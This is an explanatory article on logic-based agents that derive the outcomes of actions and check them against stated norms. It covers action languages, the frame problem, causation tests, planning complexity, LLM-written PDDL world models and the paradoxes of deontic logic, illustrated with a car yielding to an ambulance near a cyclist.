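# Logic-based agents that choose actions by calculating outcomes and matching them to stated norms

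## What the agent consists of and what it has to do

A norm-guided logical agent is a computer program that holds an explicit description of the world, derives from it what each available action would bring about, and picks an action whose outcome fits a set of stated norms. As is usual in artificial intelligence, "agent" means anything that observes a changing world and acts on it, such as a robot or the control software of a car. The agent is logical because its description of the world and its norms both consist of sentences, and it infers a decision from them in steps that a person can read and follow.

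The design has three parts. The world model describes the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent and what each action brings about. The norms state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often only under some condition. The selection rule uses the comparison of outcomes to choose one action. A designer can usually change one part without changing the others. For example, a designer would update the norms for a new traffic law and the world model for new brakes.

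The agent runs in a loop. It observes the world and updates its record of the current state. It then derives the outcome of each candidate action, compares each outcome with the norms, and acts. Then it observes again, partly because the action may have failed.

The world model and the norms both restrict what an agent does, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes them by whether the agent can violate them. An agent cannot violate a physical limit, though its knowledge of the limit may be wrong. It can violate a norm, and may incur a sanction if it does. So the fact that a car cannot pass through a wall belongs in the world model, and the rule against driving on the pavement belongs among the norms. The world model needs correcting if it predicts that the car will stop in twenty metres and the car takes thirty, but the norm doesn't need correcting when a car drives on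 the pavement.

### States, outcomes and norms

A state lists which facts in the world model's vocabulary are true and which are false at a given moment. The example that follows needs only three facts, taken from *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026): an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind (*e*), a cyclist is to the right of the car (*c*), and the car moves right (*r*). Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible states.

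An action takes the world from one state to another. Its outcome is whatever follows from it according to the world model, including the states passed through on the way. These intermediate states matter for longer plans. For example, a car that swerves through a cycle lane and comes back ends up in a state that breaks no norm, so a norm about cycle lanes has to apply to the intermediate states as well.

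Three operators express the norms. O*r* means that moving right is obligatory, F*r* that it is forbidden, and P*r* that it is permitted. One operator would be enough, since F*r* is equivalent to an obligation not to move right, and P*r* to the absence of F*r*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* lists five statuses that are traditional in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible (the agent may leave it undone) and optional (the agent may do it or leave it). A permitted action is not always optional. Moving right for an ambulance, for example, is normally permitted but also obligatory.

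Most useful norms are conditional, and the condition is written after a vertical bar. For example, O(*r*|*e*) means that moving right is obligatory given that an emergency vehicle is approaching. Once the agent has established *e*, it can infer the unconditional obligation O*r*, a step logicians call detachment.

An outcome violates a norm when the norm applies and the outcome does not meet it. The obligation O(*r*|*e*) is violated when *e* is true and *r* is false. The prohibition F(*r*|*c*), "do not move right when a cyclist is there", is violated when *c* and *r* are both true, so the car cannot violate it when no cyclist is there.

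### The car with every fact known

A car detects an emergency vehicle behind it and can either move right or stay where it is. The two norms just given are in force, and there is no cyclist. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's version, the car does not know whether a cyclist is there, which changes the problem considerably. This example assumes for now that the car knows all the facts, so the comparison fits in a small table.

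| Action | Outcome | Norm: move right for an emergency vehicle | Norm: do not move right when a cyclist is there | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | *e* true, *c* false, *r* true | Applies and is met | Does not apply | 0 |
| Stay in place | *e* true, *c* false, *r* false | Applies and is violated | Does not apply | 1 |

Under a rule that selects the action with the fewest violations, the agent moves right. This is the objective optimum, the choice with the least violation given the true facts. If a cyclist is known to be beside the car, each action violates exactly one norm, so the rule can't decide between them unless one norm has more weight than the other.

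The example makes the method look slightly easier than it is. The norm is to move right, which is already one of the agent's available actions, so the agent has almost nothing to derive from its world model. If the norm were "let the emergency vehicle pass", the agent would have to derive that moving right opens a gap, which depends on the width of the road and the other traffic. Most of the difficulty would then be in the world model rather than in the norms.

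### Where the design comes from

The idea of a program that reasons its way to an action is almost as old as artificial intelligence. In *Programs with Common Sense*, presented at a symposium in 1958, McCarthy (1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would deduce what to do from facts declared to it as sentences. McCarthy and Minsky, in a progress report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described it as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. An imperative such as "Move right" serves one occasion, but a program can combine a declarative sentence such as "An emergency vehicle is approaching" with other facts it has stored.

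Deducing an action and judging it by norms are separate skills, and the study of norms developed largely within deontic logic. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, points out that traditional deontic logic covers little of what an agent has to do. It describes the states an agent should seek to remain in, but leaves out the planning, selecting, committing and executing needed to reach a goal. In one of his examples, an agent going to the airport must find a sequence of actions that turns the current state into one in which it has arrived.

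*Computational Logic and Human Thinking* (Kowalski, 2010) describes an agent that joins the two halves fairly completely. The agent stores beliefs and goals as conditional sentences, "if these conditions, then this conclusion", and reasons with them in both directions. An observation triggers a standing goal, such as "if there is an emergency, then I get help". The agent reasons backward from the goal to find actions that would achieve it, then reasons forward from each action, as though it had already performed it, to derive the consequences before deciding. Kowalski illustrates this with Aesop's crow, who answers the fox's praise by singing and so drops his cheese. If the crow had first derived the consequences of singing, he could have flown off or swallowed the cheese instead.

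Norms enter this cycle as a special kind of goal. Kowalski writes a prohibition as a conditional whose conclusion is "false", such as "if you steal, then false". The agent can keep this conditional true only by keeping its condition false, so it rejects any candidate action that leads to "false". A lecture in the course *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with an imaginary public safety machine. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. The machine stands on a footbridge next to a heavy man named John, and its goal is to respond to the danger. Reasoning backward from that goal, it finds that it could stop the trolley by throwing John onto the track. It then treats this action like an observation in a possible future and reasons forward to the consequences. Throwing John in front of the trolley would kill him, and the machine has a prohibition on killing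 innocent bystanders like him, so it abandons the plan and ignores the danger.

Whether that is the right thing to do is famously disputed, and the lecture does not settle it. It assumes the prohibition and concedes that knowing what is right may be a harder problem than building the machine. This limit applies to the whole approach, because the agent can conform to the norms it has, but its conformity is only as good as those norms. The prohibition covers killing and does not mention throwing. The agent connects the two through one sentence in its world model, which states that a person kills another if he throws him in front of a train. Without that sentence, the same agent with the same prohibition would throw John off the bridge and register no violation.

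Kowalski's "false" makes a prohibition absolute, but a designer can choose a weaker form. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes NoA, an earlier architecture by Kollingbaum and Norman that labels actions as forbidden without removing them, so that the agent can still choose one when its norms conflict. The central idea is still in use. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) presents a logic in which the agent simulates its available actions and compares their outcomes before committing to one. None of the simulated actions counts as the actual one.

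### Two other ways to choose

An agent can choose actions without calculating their outcomes or matching them to norms. A thermostat turns the heat on when the room is more than two degrees below the target and off when it is more than two degrees above. Kowalski's imaginary wood louse follows three rules: move forward if the way is clear, turn right if there is an obstacle, and stop if tired. When the louse is tired and the way is clear, two rules call for incompatible actions, and it chooses between them by a fixed priority, without predicting what either would lead to.

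A car could work like the louse, with the rule "if there is a siren behind, move right". In the table above, it would do exactly what the reasoning agent does, and faster. Its designer could add "unless a cyclist is there" to cover that case too. This is a reasonable way to build an agent. Kowalski himself shows how a designer can do all the reasoning in advance and install only the resulting rules, and some tasks, such as Thomason's example of table tennis, leave no time to reflect.

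Fixed rules can fail in cases the designer did not think of. Kowalski gives the example of an emergency on the London Underground. A passenger who knows only the rule "if there is smoke, press the alarm button" may not realise that anything is wrong when the button is broken. A passenger who knows that the button alerts the driver, and that the driver can get help, can look for another way to do so. Similarly, if a lorry has broken down on the right-hand side of the road, a car that follows fixed rules still moves right unless somebody wrote a rule about lorries. A car that reasons about outcomes infers that it would collide with the lorry, provided its world model treats lorries as solid. The advantage of reasoning therefore depends on how much a general description covers that a list of special cases leaves out.

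The other rival does predict outcomes, but it compares them by a single number. In decision theory an agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and multiplies it by the probability of that outcome. An action with *n* possible outcomes has the expected utility

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*u*ₙ

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Kowalski's example is an umbrella. Say that taking it is worth 1 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 2 if the day stays dry and −8 if it rains. With a probability *P* of rain, leaving it at home has an expected utility of 2 − 10*P*, so the umbrella is worth taking once the chance of rain passes 10 per cent.

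An agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility can always choose between two bad options, and its calculations account for uncertainty from the start. But Kowalski objects that in most everyday situations an agent lacks the utilities, the probabilities and the time to calculate. Thomason's example is a factory scheduler who has to meet order dates, limit half-finished work, make full use of the machines and avoid disruption. It is not clear that any single coherent utility function reconciles these aims, and sales staff and production managers would want different ones. A single total also hides the reasons for a choice. If a car scores moving right at 7.2 and staying put at 6.9, the scores don't show whether it took a cyclist into account.

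An agent with stated norms can report which norm it violated and why that norm applied. It may still optimise a single number, as a utility-based agent does. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and have the agent minimise the total weight of the norms it violates, which they acknowledge is a broadly utilitarian approach. Their agent differs in that every contribution to the total comes from a norm that somebody wrote down and can inspect.

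Kowalski also distinguishes his agent from classical planners, artificial intelligence programs that search for sequences of actions leading to a goal. These programs commonly ignore unintended consequences. For example, a planner whose only goal is to let the ambulance through can reach that goal without calculating how its plan affects the cyclist.

### What has to hold for the method to work

The car gets the right answer in the table because the example gives it several things that a car on a real road would have to obtain for itself.

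The agent first needs a world model that lets it correctly derive what would happen if it acted, including side effects. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* states that an agent whose internal model misses physical constraints cannot be trusted to act safely. The agent must also finish the derivation before it has to act.

The agent has to be able to check each norm against a state. It can easily do this for "move right if an emergency vehicle approaches", but it can check "drive considerately" only after someone specifies which facts make driving considerate. Traffic law also includes exceptions, deadlines and duties that arise only after someone has broken an earlier one, and the notation has to represent all of these without producing absurd conclusions.

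The selection rule also has to return an action in every situation the agent can meet. The designer has to decide what it should return when every action violates some norm, as with the cyclist in plain view, or when the car cannot tell whether there is a cyclist.

The agent's symbols must also correspond to things in the world. The letter *c* is useful only if it is true when there is a cyclist, and it will be wrongly set to false if a cyclist in the camera image is mistaken for a signpost. Another difficulty is that an agent included in its own world model must reason about what would follow from actions it may be able to prove it will not take. Someone must also verify that the program works as designed before the car goes on the road.

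These conditions must all hold, because strength in one does not make up for failure in another. A car with flawless norms but a world model that contains no cyclists will drive into a cyclist and record no violations.

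## Building the world model and calculating outcomes

An agent can foresee that an action will injure the cyclist only if its world model connects that action to the cyclist. Designers do better to describe each small step separately and let the agent derive the outcome, because a single rule such as "moving right hurts the cyclist" would be false whenever the road is clear. They write these descriptions in an action language, a small formal language for stating what actions and other events do. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) define an action language in which several events can happen at once.

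### Writing down an action and deriving its outcome

In this language, each event has a condition and a list of effects. An action happens only if its condition holds and the agent chooses it, while an exogenous event happens by itself as soon as its condition holds.

The car needs five facts: an emergency vehicle, here an ambulance, is behind it (*e*); a cyclist is to its right (*c*); the car has moved right (*r*); the ambulance has passed (*p*); and the cyclist is hurt (*h*).

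| Event | Kind | Condition | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Action | not *r* | *r* |
| Stay in place | Action | none | none |
| Ambulance passes | Exogenous | *e* and *r* | *p*, not *e* |
| Collision | Exogenous | *r* and *c* and not *h* | *h* |

To derive the next state, the agent finds which effects of the current events are not already true. It updates those facts and copies the rest from the current state.

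| Time | True facts | Events at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *e*, *c* | Move right |
| 1 | *e*, *c*, *r* | Ambulance passes, Collision |
| 2 | *c*, *r*, *p*, *h* | none |

Moving right lets the ambulance through and hurts the cyclist, although no single line of the model links the action to the injury. If *c* is false at the start, then under the same rules the ambulance still gets through but there is no collision.

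Sarmiento and colleagues translate their language into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every consistent set of conclusions. Slightly simplified, two rules do most of the work:

```
holds(F,T+1) :- initiated(F,T).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not terminated(F,T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". A fact holds at the next moment if some event makes it true now, or if it holds now and no event ends it. The expression `not terminated(F,T)` counts as true when `terminated(F,T)` cannot be derived from the program.

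Baral and Gelfond (2005), in *Logic Programming and Reasoning about Actions*, give the exact test for an answer set. The test takes a candidate set of conclusions, deletes every rule that contains `not L` for some *L* in the candidate, and then deletes the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules. The candidate is an answer set if it is a smallest set that satisfies the remaining rules. For the cyclist, who is there at time 0, the candidate "there at 0, there at 1" passes because no rule ends the cyclist's presence. The candidate "there at 0, presence ended at 0" fails because none of the remaining rules supports the ending.

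The same program can search for plans. The designer lets the solver pick an action at each step and rejects every answer set that does not reach the goal, so each remaining answer set contains a plan. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022) surveys some twenty-five years of work on this method.

### The frame problem

Researchers took decades to get the rule that copies unchanged facts right, although it looks trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with an object that somebody paints blue and then moves to the garden. Given one formula for painting and one for moving, classical logic can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither formula rules out that moving changes an object's colour.

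The designer could fix this by writing down every fact that each event leaves unchanged. The car's model has four events and five facts, which makes twenty pairs. The event changes the fact in only four of these pairs, so the designer would have to add sixteen statements such as "moving right does not remove the cyclist". With 100 events and 1,000 facts, the number of statements would approach 100,000.

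The accepted solution is to assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which is called the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express this law because the law has an open-ended list of exceptions, and a new premise in classical logic never removes an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can make the agent withdraw a conclusion. The second rule above is the law of inertia in nonmonotonic form.

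Early versions gave strange results. In the Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott published in 1987, somebody loads a gun, waits and fires it at a target. A reasoner that only assumes as few changes as possible cannot determine whether the target dies or the gun unloads itself during the wait, since each story has one unexpected change. The car example has the same problem. Either the cyclist stays and gets hurt, or the cyclist vanishes while the car is moving and nobody gets hurt. Answer set programming excludes the second outcome because no rule supports the cyclist vanishing.

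Yang (2014), in *Representing Actions in Logic-Based Languages*, calls the frame problem solved, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says much the same about its technical form. Philosophers such as Fodor and Dreyfus have asked more broadly how an agent with a huge store of facts could know which ones are relevant to what it is doing. Many programs update only the facts mentioned in an action's listed effects and leave the rest unchanged. This works if the list is complete, but it gives the agent no way to check that. The limitation is tolerable for a car with a fixed list of facts but serious for an agent that has to handle unexpected situations.

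### Indirect effects

The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects, which it has only by way of other changes. In the car's model, the passing and the injury are both indirect effects. A designer could instead have listed *h* as an effect of moving right whenever *c* is true. Sarmiento and colleagues object that such descriptions are less general. For example, every other event that brings the car to the right edge, such as a skid, would need the same clause.

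Sarmiento and colleagues also object that the shortcut can distort the moral evaluation. Some programs for the trolley problem list a death as a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it look like shooting someone. They would instead write that the lever moves the trolley, and that the trolley's movement leads to the death. Similarly, if pressing a light switch starts a fire because the circuit is faulty, they would write the fire as a separate exogenous event.

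Exogenous events take a step of time, but some indirect effects are immediate. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves with it. Several action languages therefore allow laws that hold within a single state, such as "the spoon is wherever the cup is". The car's model lacks such a law, so at time 1 the car has reached the cyclist's position but the cyclist is still unhurt.

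### Preconditions without end

In the table, the only precondition for moving right is that the car is not already on the right. A real car also needs grip, working steering and no kerb in the way, and the list could go on indefinitely, which is known as the qualification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a plan to get to the airport, which an earthquake, a meteor strike or a road accident could ruin. A sensible traveller ignores the first two and often the third.

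The usual solution is another default assumption, that the action works unless the agent can derive that something prevents it. In Baral and Gelfond's action language, a designer can keep adding statements that declare an action impossible under given conditions. Suppose the designer adds that ice prevents the car from moving right. As long as the agent has no evidence of ice, it still concludes that the car will reach the right edge. Once it learns of ice, it withdraws that conclusion and the ones about the passing and the collision, and the designer doesn't have to change any other rule.

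This gives the agent a way to ignore possibilities but doesn't determine which ones it can safely ignore. People leave out contingencies because they are unlikely, because checking them would take too much time or effort, or out of laziness. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone has separated these reasons. The encyclopedia also notes that by the end of the 1980s researchers clearly preferred probabilities to nonmonotonic logic for many kinds of uncertain reasoning.

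### Actions with uncertain results

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a world model in which each action leads to next states with given probabilities. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, defines it by five parts:

- a set *S* of states
- a set *A* of actions
- the probability *P*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′
- the reward *R*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) for that transition
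- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

The agent uses the first three parts to predict what will happen, and the reward and discount factor to rank the results. It can rank them by stated norms instead.

The probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. So if a norm refers to the past, such as whether the car has already given way once, the designer has to store that fact in the state.

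Say the road is wet. Moving right succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the car stays in the middle. While the car stays in place, the ambulance gets past in any one step with probability 0.8 if the car is at the right edge and 0.2 if it is in the middle. It cannot pass while the car is moving over. To find the probability of an outcome after two steps, the agent multiplies along each path that leads to it and adds up the paths:

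*P*(*s*₂) = Σ *P*(*s*₁ | *s*₀, *a*₀) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *a*₁), summed over every intermediate state *s*₁

If the car moves right and then stays in place, the ambulance has passed after two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the car stays in the middle for both steps, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36.

The agent needs a source for these numbers. It can learn to act well by trial and error, but Stenseke points out that some trials in the real world could be catastrophic.

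### Whether the agent caused the harm

Many norms forbid causing harm, but an agent cannot tell from the end state alone whether it caused a harm. If a cyclist is hurt, another driver may have caused the injury. Sarmiento and colleagues imagine a trolley case in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley diverts. An agent that attributes every difference between the first and last states to its own action would conclude that it caused that death.

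One worked example involves two polluters. A village gets its water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its treatment plant can handle pollution only below a certain threshold. A factory that makes loudspeakers discharges wastewater into the lake. A factory that makes life-saving medicines normally cleans its wastewater first, but its cleaning plant is broken. Either factory's discharge alone would leave the village without water. The loudspeaker factory starts production, the medicine factory starts a few hours later, and the village loses its water.

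Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. The speaker factory and the medicine factory would each have polluted the lake without the other, so by this test neither caused the harm, which is implausible.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test (necessary element of a sufficient set). Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the harm. Their agent applies the test by working backward through the record of events. The village lost its water because its plant failed at time 2. The plant failed because the discharge at time 1 had pushed pollution past the threshold. Wastewater from the speaker factory, which had started production at time 0, had triggered that discharge. The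 search stops at the start of production because that was an agent's deliberate action.

The medicine factory started at time 1, so its wastewater could only contribute to a discharge at time 2. The pollution was already above the threshold by then, so that discharge changed nothing and no causal chain connects the medicine factory to the harm. If both factories start at time 0, each belongs to its own sufficient set and both are causes.

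The main competing definition is Halpern and Pearl's. It handles such cases by holding some facts fixed, even when this contradicts how the world works, and testing whether the harm would then have depended on the act. Sarmiento and colleagues reject it because somebody has to choose which facts to hold fixed, and they want causation to rest only on what happened. They prove that their answer set program finds exactly the causes their own definition specifies.

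Their verdict on the medicine factory is still open to doubt. In the story, the factory's discharge doubles the pollution, but the model can't represent the doubling because it has only one yes-or-no fact for "above the threshold". An agent in charge of that factory could conclude that it may pollute freely as long as someone else has polluted first. A finer scale would capture the extra pollution. A norm against discharging untreated wastewater would avoid the problem, since it applies regardless of who polluted first.

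Like Wright, Sarmiento and colleagues keep causation separate from blame. When both factories are causes, their definition leaves open whether making medicines excuses one of them. The definition has two gaps for an agent that has to follow norms. It doesn't yet cover prevention, so it can't identify an agent that could have averted the harm and did nothing. It also assumes that the result of every event is certain, so it can't be applied directly to an MDP.

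### What the calculation costs

A world model with five yes-or-no facts has 32 possible states, few enough to check one by one. Each further fact doubles the number, so 20 facts give 1,048,576. The number of action sequences grows even faster. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 100 million sequences of 8 steps. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish in under two minutes, but checking every sequence of 16 steps would take it about 317 years.

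A good planner doesn't try every sequence, but no known method avoids this growth in every case. Stenseke cites results by Bylander from 1991 and 1994 among the proofs that many planning tasks are PSPACE-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Sometimes even the shortest plan is very long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

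Stenseke then asks how hard it is to choose well, even for an agent that can easily predict outcomes. The agent may consult an oracle that gives the moral value of any plan in a single step. Picking the best of *n* single actions takes *n* questions. But two good actions can combine badly, so the agent has to ask about all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to find the best one. If the order of the actions also matters, the number of questions grows factorially. Four actions take 15 questions if order doesn't matter and 64 if it does, while ten actions take 1,023 and 9,864,100.

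Without the oracle, the computation is even harder. Working out probabilities in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which, is NP-hard in general, even approximately, so there is probably no efficient method. When the agent cannot fully observe the state of an MDP, finding the best course of action is PSPACE-complete over a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can do it in every case over an unlimited number. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

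That conclusion applies to machines that must find the best action in every possible case, and Stenseke accepts that small or well-structured problems can be easy. A norm-guided agent can also stop at the first plan that violates no norms instead of finding the best one. But if every plan violates some norm, the agent may have to search very widely to find that out, and then it has to look for the plan with the least violation, which is again an optimisation problem.

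In practice, designers shorten the search with heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal, so that the planner can try promising actions first. Another shortcut is to accept the first plan found. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) used a planner setting that does this, with a limit of one minute and four gigabytes of memory, on test problems that needed plans of 2 to 557 steps. The first plan may not be the best one. It may violate a norm that a slightly longer plan would have respected, unless the planner checks norms as it searches.

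Another shortcut is to look only a few steps ahead. With 10 actions, a horizon of three steps leaves 1,000 sequences instead of 100 million. But the agent then misses anything that happens later. The car would go wrong with a horizon of one step, because the collision with the cyclist comes one step after the car moves right.

Abstraction leaves out facts or merges them. Dropping *c* from the car's model cuts the number of states from 32 to 16, but the model can then no longer represent collisions. So the designer has to know which facts the norms depend on before deciding what to leave out.

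Designers can also replace the search with a program written in advance. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write Python programs, each meant to solve any problem from a given domain. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard format for planners' world models. The programs solved more problems than conventional planners within the same time and memory, including some problems with several hundred relevant objects. They are provably sound, but only relative to the world model that the language model received.

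### World models written by language models

Experts have traditionally written world models by hand, which is slow. By 2026 language models could do much of the work. The easiest part is translating a goal into a formal planning language such as PDDL. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and the best reached 96 per cent.

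Writing the actions is harder because the language model has to supply preconditions and effects that the description omits. In Laule and colleagues' system, a language model drafts the PDDL files, runs a syntax checker and a planner on them, and revises them. A second language model checks the plan for steps that make no sense. Laule and colleagues then ran the final plans in a simulator with the correct rules, which the system had never seen. The best model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, produced a working plan for 95 of 106 problems, or 89.6 per cent. For nine others, it wrote a world model whose plan failed in the simulator. When the same model planned without writing a world model, it solved at most 74.5 per cent of the problems.

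A typical mistake was a missing precondition. In a puzzle with rings stacked on pegs, the models often allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another. Without the second language model to point this out, success on that puzzle fell from 93.3 to 40 per cent. The choice of language model mattered even more, with Gemma 4 31b solving 65 of the 106 problems and Llama 4 Scout none. Laule and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested only open-weight models, so 2026 systems could probably score higher.

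Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, tested a similar system on ten standard domains. With two language models, planners found plans for 95 and 93 per cent of the problems, compared with 53 and 71 per cent when the same models wrote each world model in a single pass. The generated models contained 97 to 99 per cent of the correct preconditions and effects on average, but a few missing lines can make a world model unusable for planning. In Barman, the most complex domain, GPT-5-mini recovered 93 per cent of the preconditions and 92 per cent of the effects, yet planners could solve only a third of the problems.

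Liu and colleagues' success rate also needs careful reading, because it counts plans found under the generated model without testing them against the correct one. A missing precondition can even raise the score by making plans easier to find. Their coverage figure does not penalise invented effects either. Laule and colleagues' simulator is a stricter test, but it also checks only whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. If a language model wrote the car's world model and left out the cyclist, the resulting plan could pass both checks, since the car would still move right and the ambulance would still get through.

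## Writing norms in a form that can be checked

To make the agent reject plans that injure the cyclist, the designer has to write a norm against hurting cyclists in a notation that lets a program check outcomes against it. This is easy for a single prohibition but harder when norms have conditions and exceptions, because the logic behind the notation determines what else follows from the stated norms, and some of those conclusions can be absurd.

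### Standard deontic logic

Most formal work on norms either uses standard deontic logic or reacts against it. The system descends from one that the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. It adds the operator O to propositional logic, the logic of "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it these axioms and rules:

- Every tautology of propositional logic is a theorem.
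- Distribution: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and its condition is obligatory, so is its conclusion.
- No conflicts: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- From *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

Necessitation is odd, since it makes it obligatory that it either rains or doesn't. Logicians mostly accept it because it keeps the mathematics simple.

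The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, much like the states in a world model. At least one world is always acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in it. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every acceptable world. *p* is permitted if it holds in at least one acceptable world and forbidden if it holds in none. If an ambulance is behind the car and no cyclist is near, the car moves right in every acceptable world, so O*r* is true.

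This interpretation sorts worlds only into acceptable and unacceptable, so an agent that can reach only unacceptable worlds cannot tell from it which of them is less bad. The logic also cannot describe a car with an ambulance behind it and a cyclist beside it if the norms about them create conflicting obligations. Deleting the no-conflicts axiom does not help, because the remaining axioms then make everything obligatory whenever two obligations contradict each other.

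### Two derivations that go wrong

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a strange inference about a letter. Let *m* mean that somebody mails the letter and *b* that somebody burns it.

1. *m* → (*m* ∨ *b*) is a tautology.
2. O(*m* → (*m* ∨ *b*)), by necessitation.
3. O*m* → O(*m* ∨ *b*), by distribution.
4. O*m* is the stated norm.
5. O(*m* ∨ *b*), from lines 3 and 4.

So an obligation to mail the letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which the agent can meet by burning it. The first three lines work for any *p* that logically implies *q*, and logicians call this general rule inheritance. If Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, inheritance also makes it obligatory that Smith has been robbed.

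Some logicians reply that Ross's conclusion is harmless, since burning the letter still violates the original norm. For a norm-guided agent, this defence works as long as the agent compares outcomes only with stated norms. If it also counted derived obligations, its violation counts would be meaningless. Burning the letter violates O*m*, but also O(*m* ∨ *x*) for every false *x*, so one act would produce any number of violations.

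Roderick Chisholm's puzzle from 1963 is more serious. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours (*g*). If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming (*t*). If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The norm for the case where he stays at home is a contrary-to-duty norm, one that applies only after someone has violated another norm. The four sentences are obviously consistent, but the most natural translation leads to a contradiction:

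1. O*g*
2. O(*g* → *t*)
3. ¬*g* → O¬*t*
4. ¬*g*
5. O*g* → O*t*, from line 2 by distribution.
6. O*t*, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬*t*, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O¬*t*, from line 6 by no conflicts.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places, and rewriting them to match, an obvious response, makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from line 1 by inheritance. O(¬*g* → *t*) also follows from line 1, so Jones would be under both "if you stay at home, don't tell them" and "if you stay at home, tell them". If line 2 becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false condition is automatically true.

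An agent that has to follow the law will meet many norms like this, since rules about compensation, apologies and accidents all assume that something has already gone wrong. Some solutions separate the duties by time. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, the duty to apologise arises only after someone has broken a promise, so it applies later than the duty to keep the promise. But Jones would have to tell his neighbours before he set off, so time does not separate his duties.

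### Conditional norms and detachment

The problem comes from the arrow, which stands for the material conditional. Propositional logic counts "if *p* then *q*" as false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. The obligation operator O can go in either of two places in this conditional.

The norm "if an ambulance is there, the car must move right" can be written as *e* → O*r*. This formula is true whenever no ambulance is there, but so is the formula for any other norm with the same condition, such as "if an ambulance is there, the car must stop immediately". The formula *e* → O*r* also allows no exceptions, because it implies (*e* ∧ *c*) → O*r*, which obliges the car to move right even when a cyclist is there.

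The norm that a car must move if an ambulance is there can be written as O(*e* → *r*), but this is equivalent to O(¬*r* → ¬*e*), an obligation that no ambulance be there if the car stays put. The problem is worse when the condition is itself forbidden. If parking in front of a hydrant is forbidden, this notation implies that anyone who parks there ought to leave the car for a week, because O¬*p* implies O(*p* → *q*) for every *q*.

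The placement of O also determines which kind of detachment a norm supports. In factual detachment, O*q* follows from "if *p*, then *q* is obligatory" and the fact that *p* is true. In deontic detachment, O*q* follows from the same norm and the obligation O*p*. The form *p* → O*q* supports only factual detachment, and O(*p* → *q*) supports only deontic detachment. Each kind looks reasonable alone, but using both leads to the conclusion that Jones is obliged both to tell his neighbours and not to tell them.

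Unrestricted factual detachment also leads to an absurd conclusion in a case James Forrester published in 1984. In his example, one ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to kill gently. If Doe is going to kill his mother, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently implies killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her.

The most common repair makes the conditional obligation O(*q*|*p*) a basic operator that does not break down into an O and an arrow. It relies on a ranking of worlds from better to worse, and O(*q*|*p*) is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. For Jones, an agent can get such a ranking by counting violations:

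| What Jones does | Violations |
|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | 0 |
| Goes without telling them | 1 |
| Stays at home and doesn't tell them | 1 |
| Stays at home but tells them he is coming | 2 |

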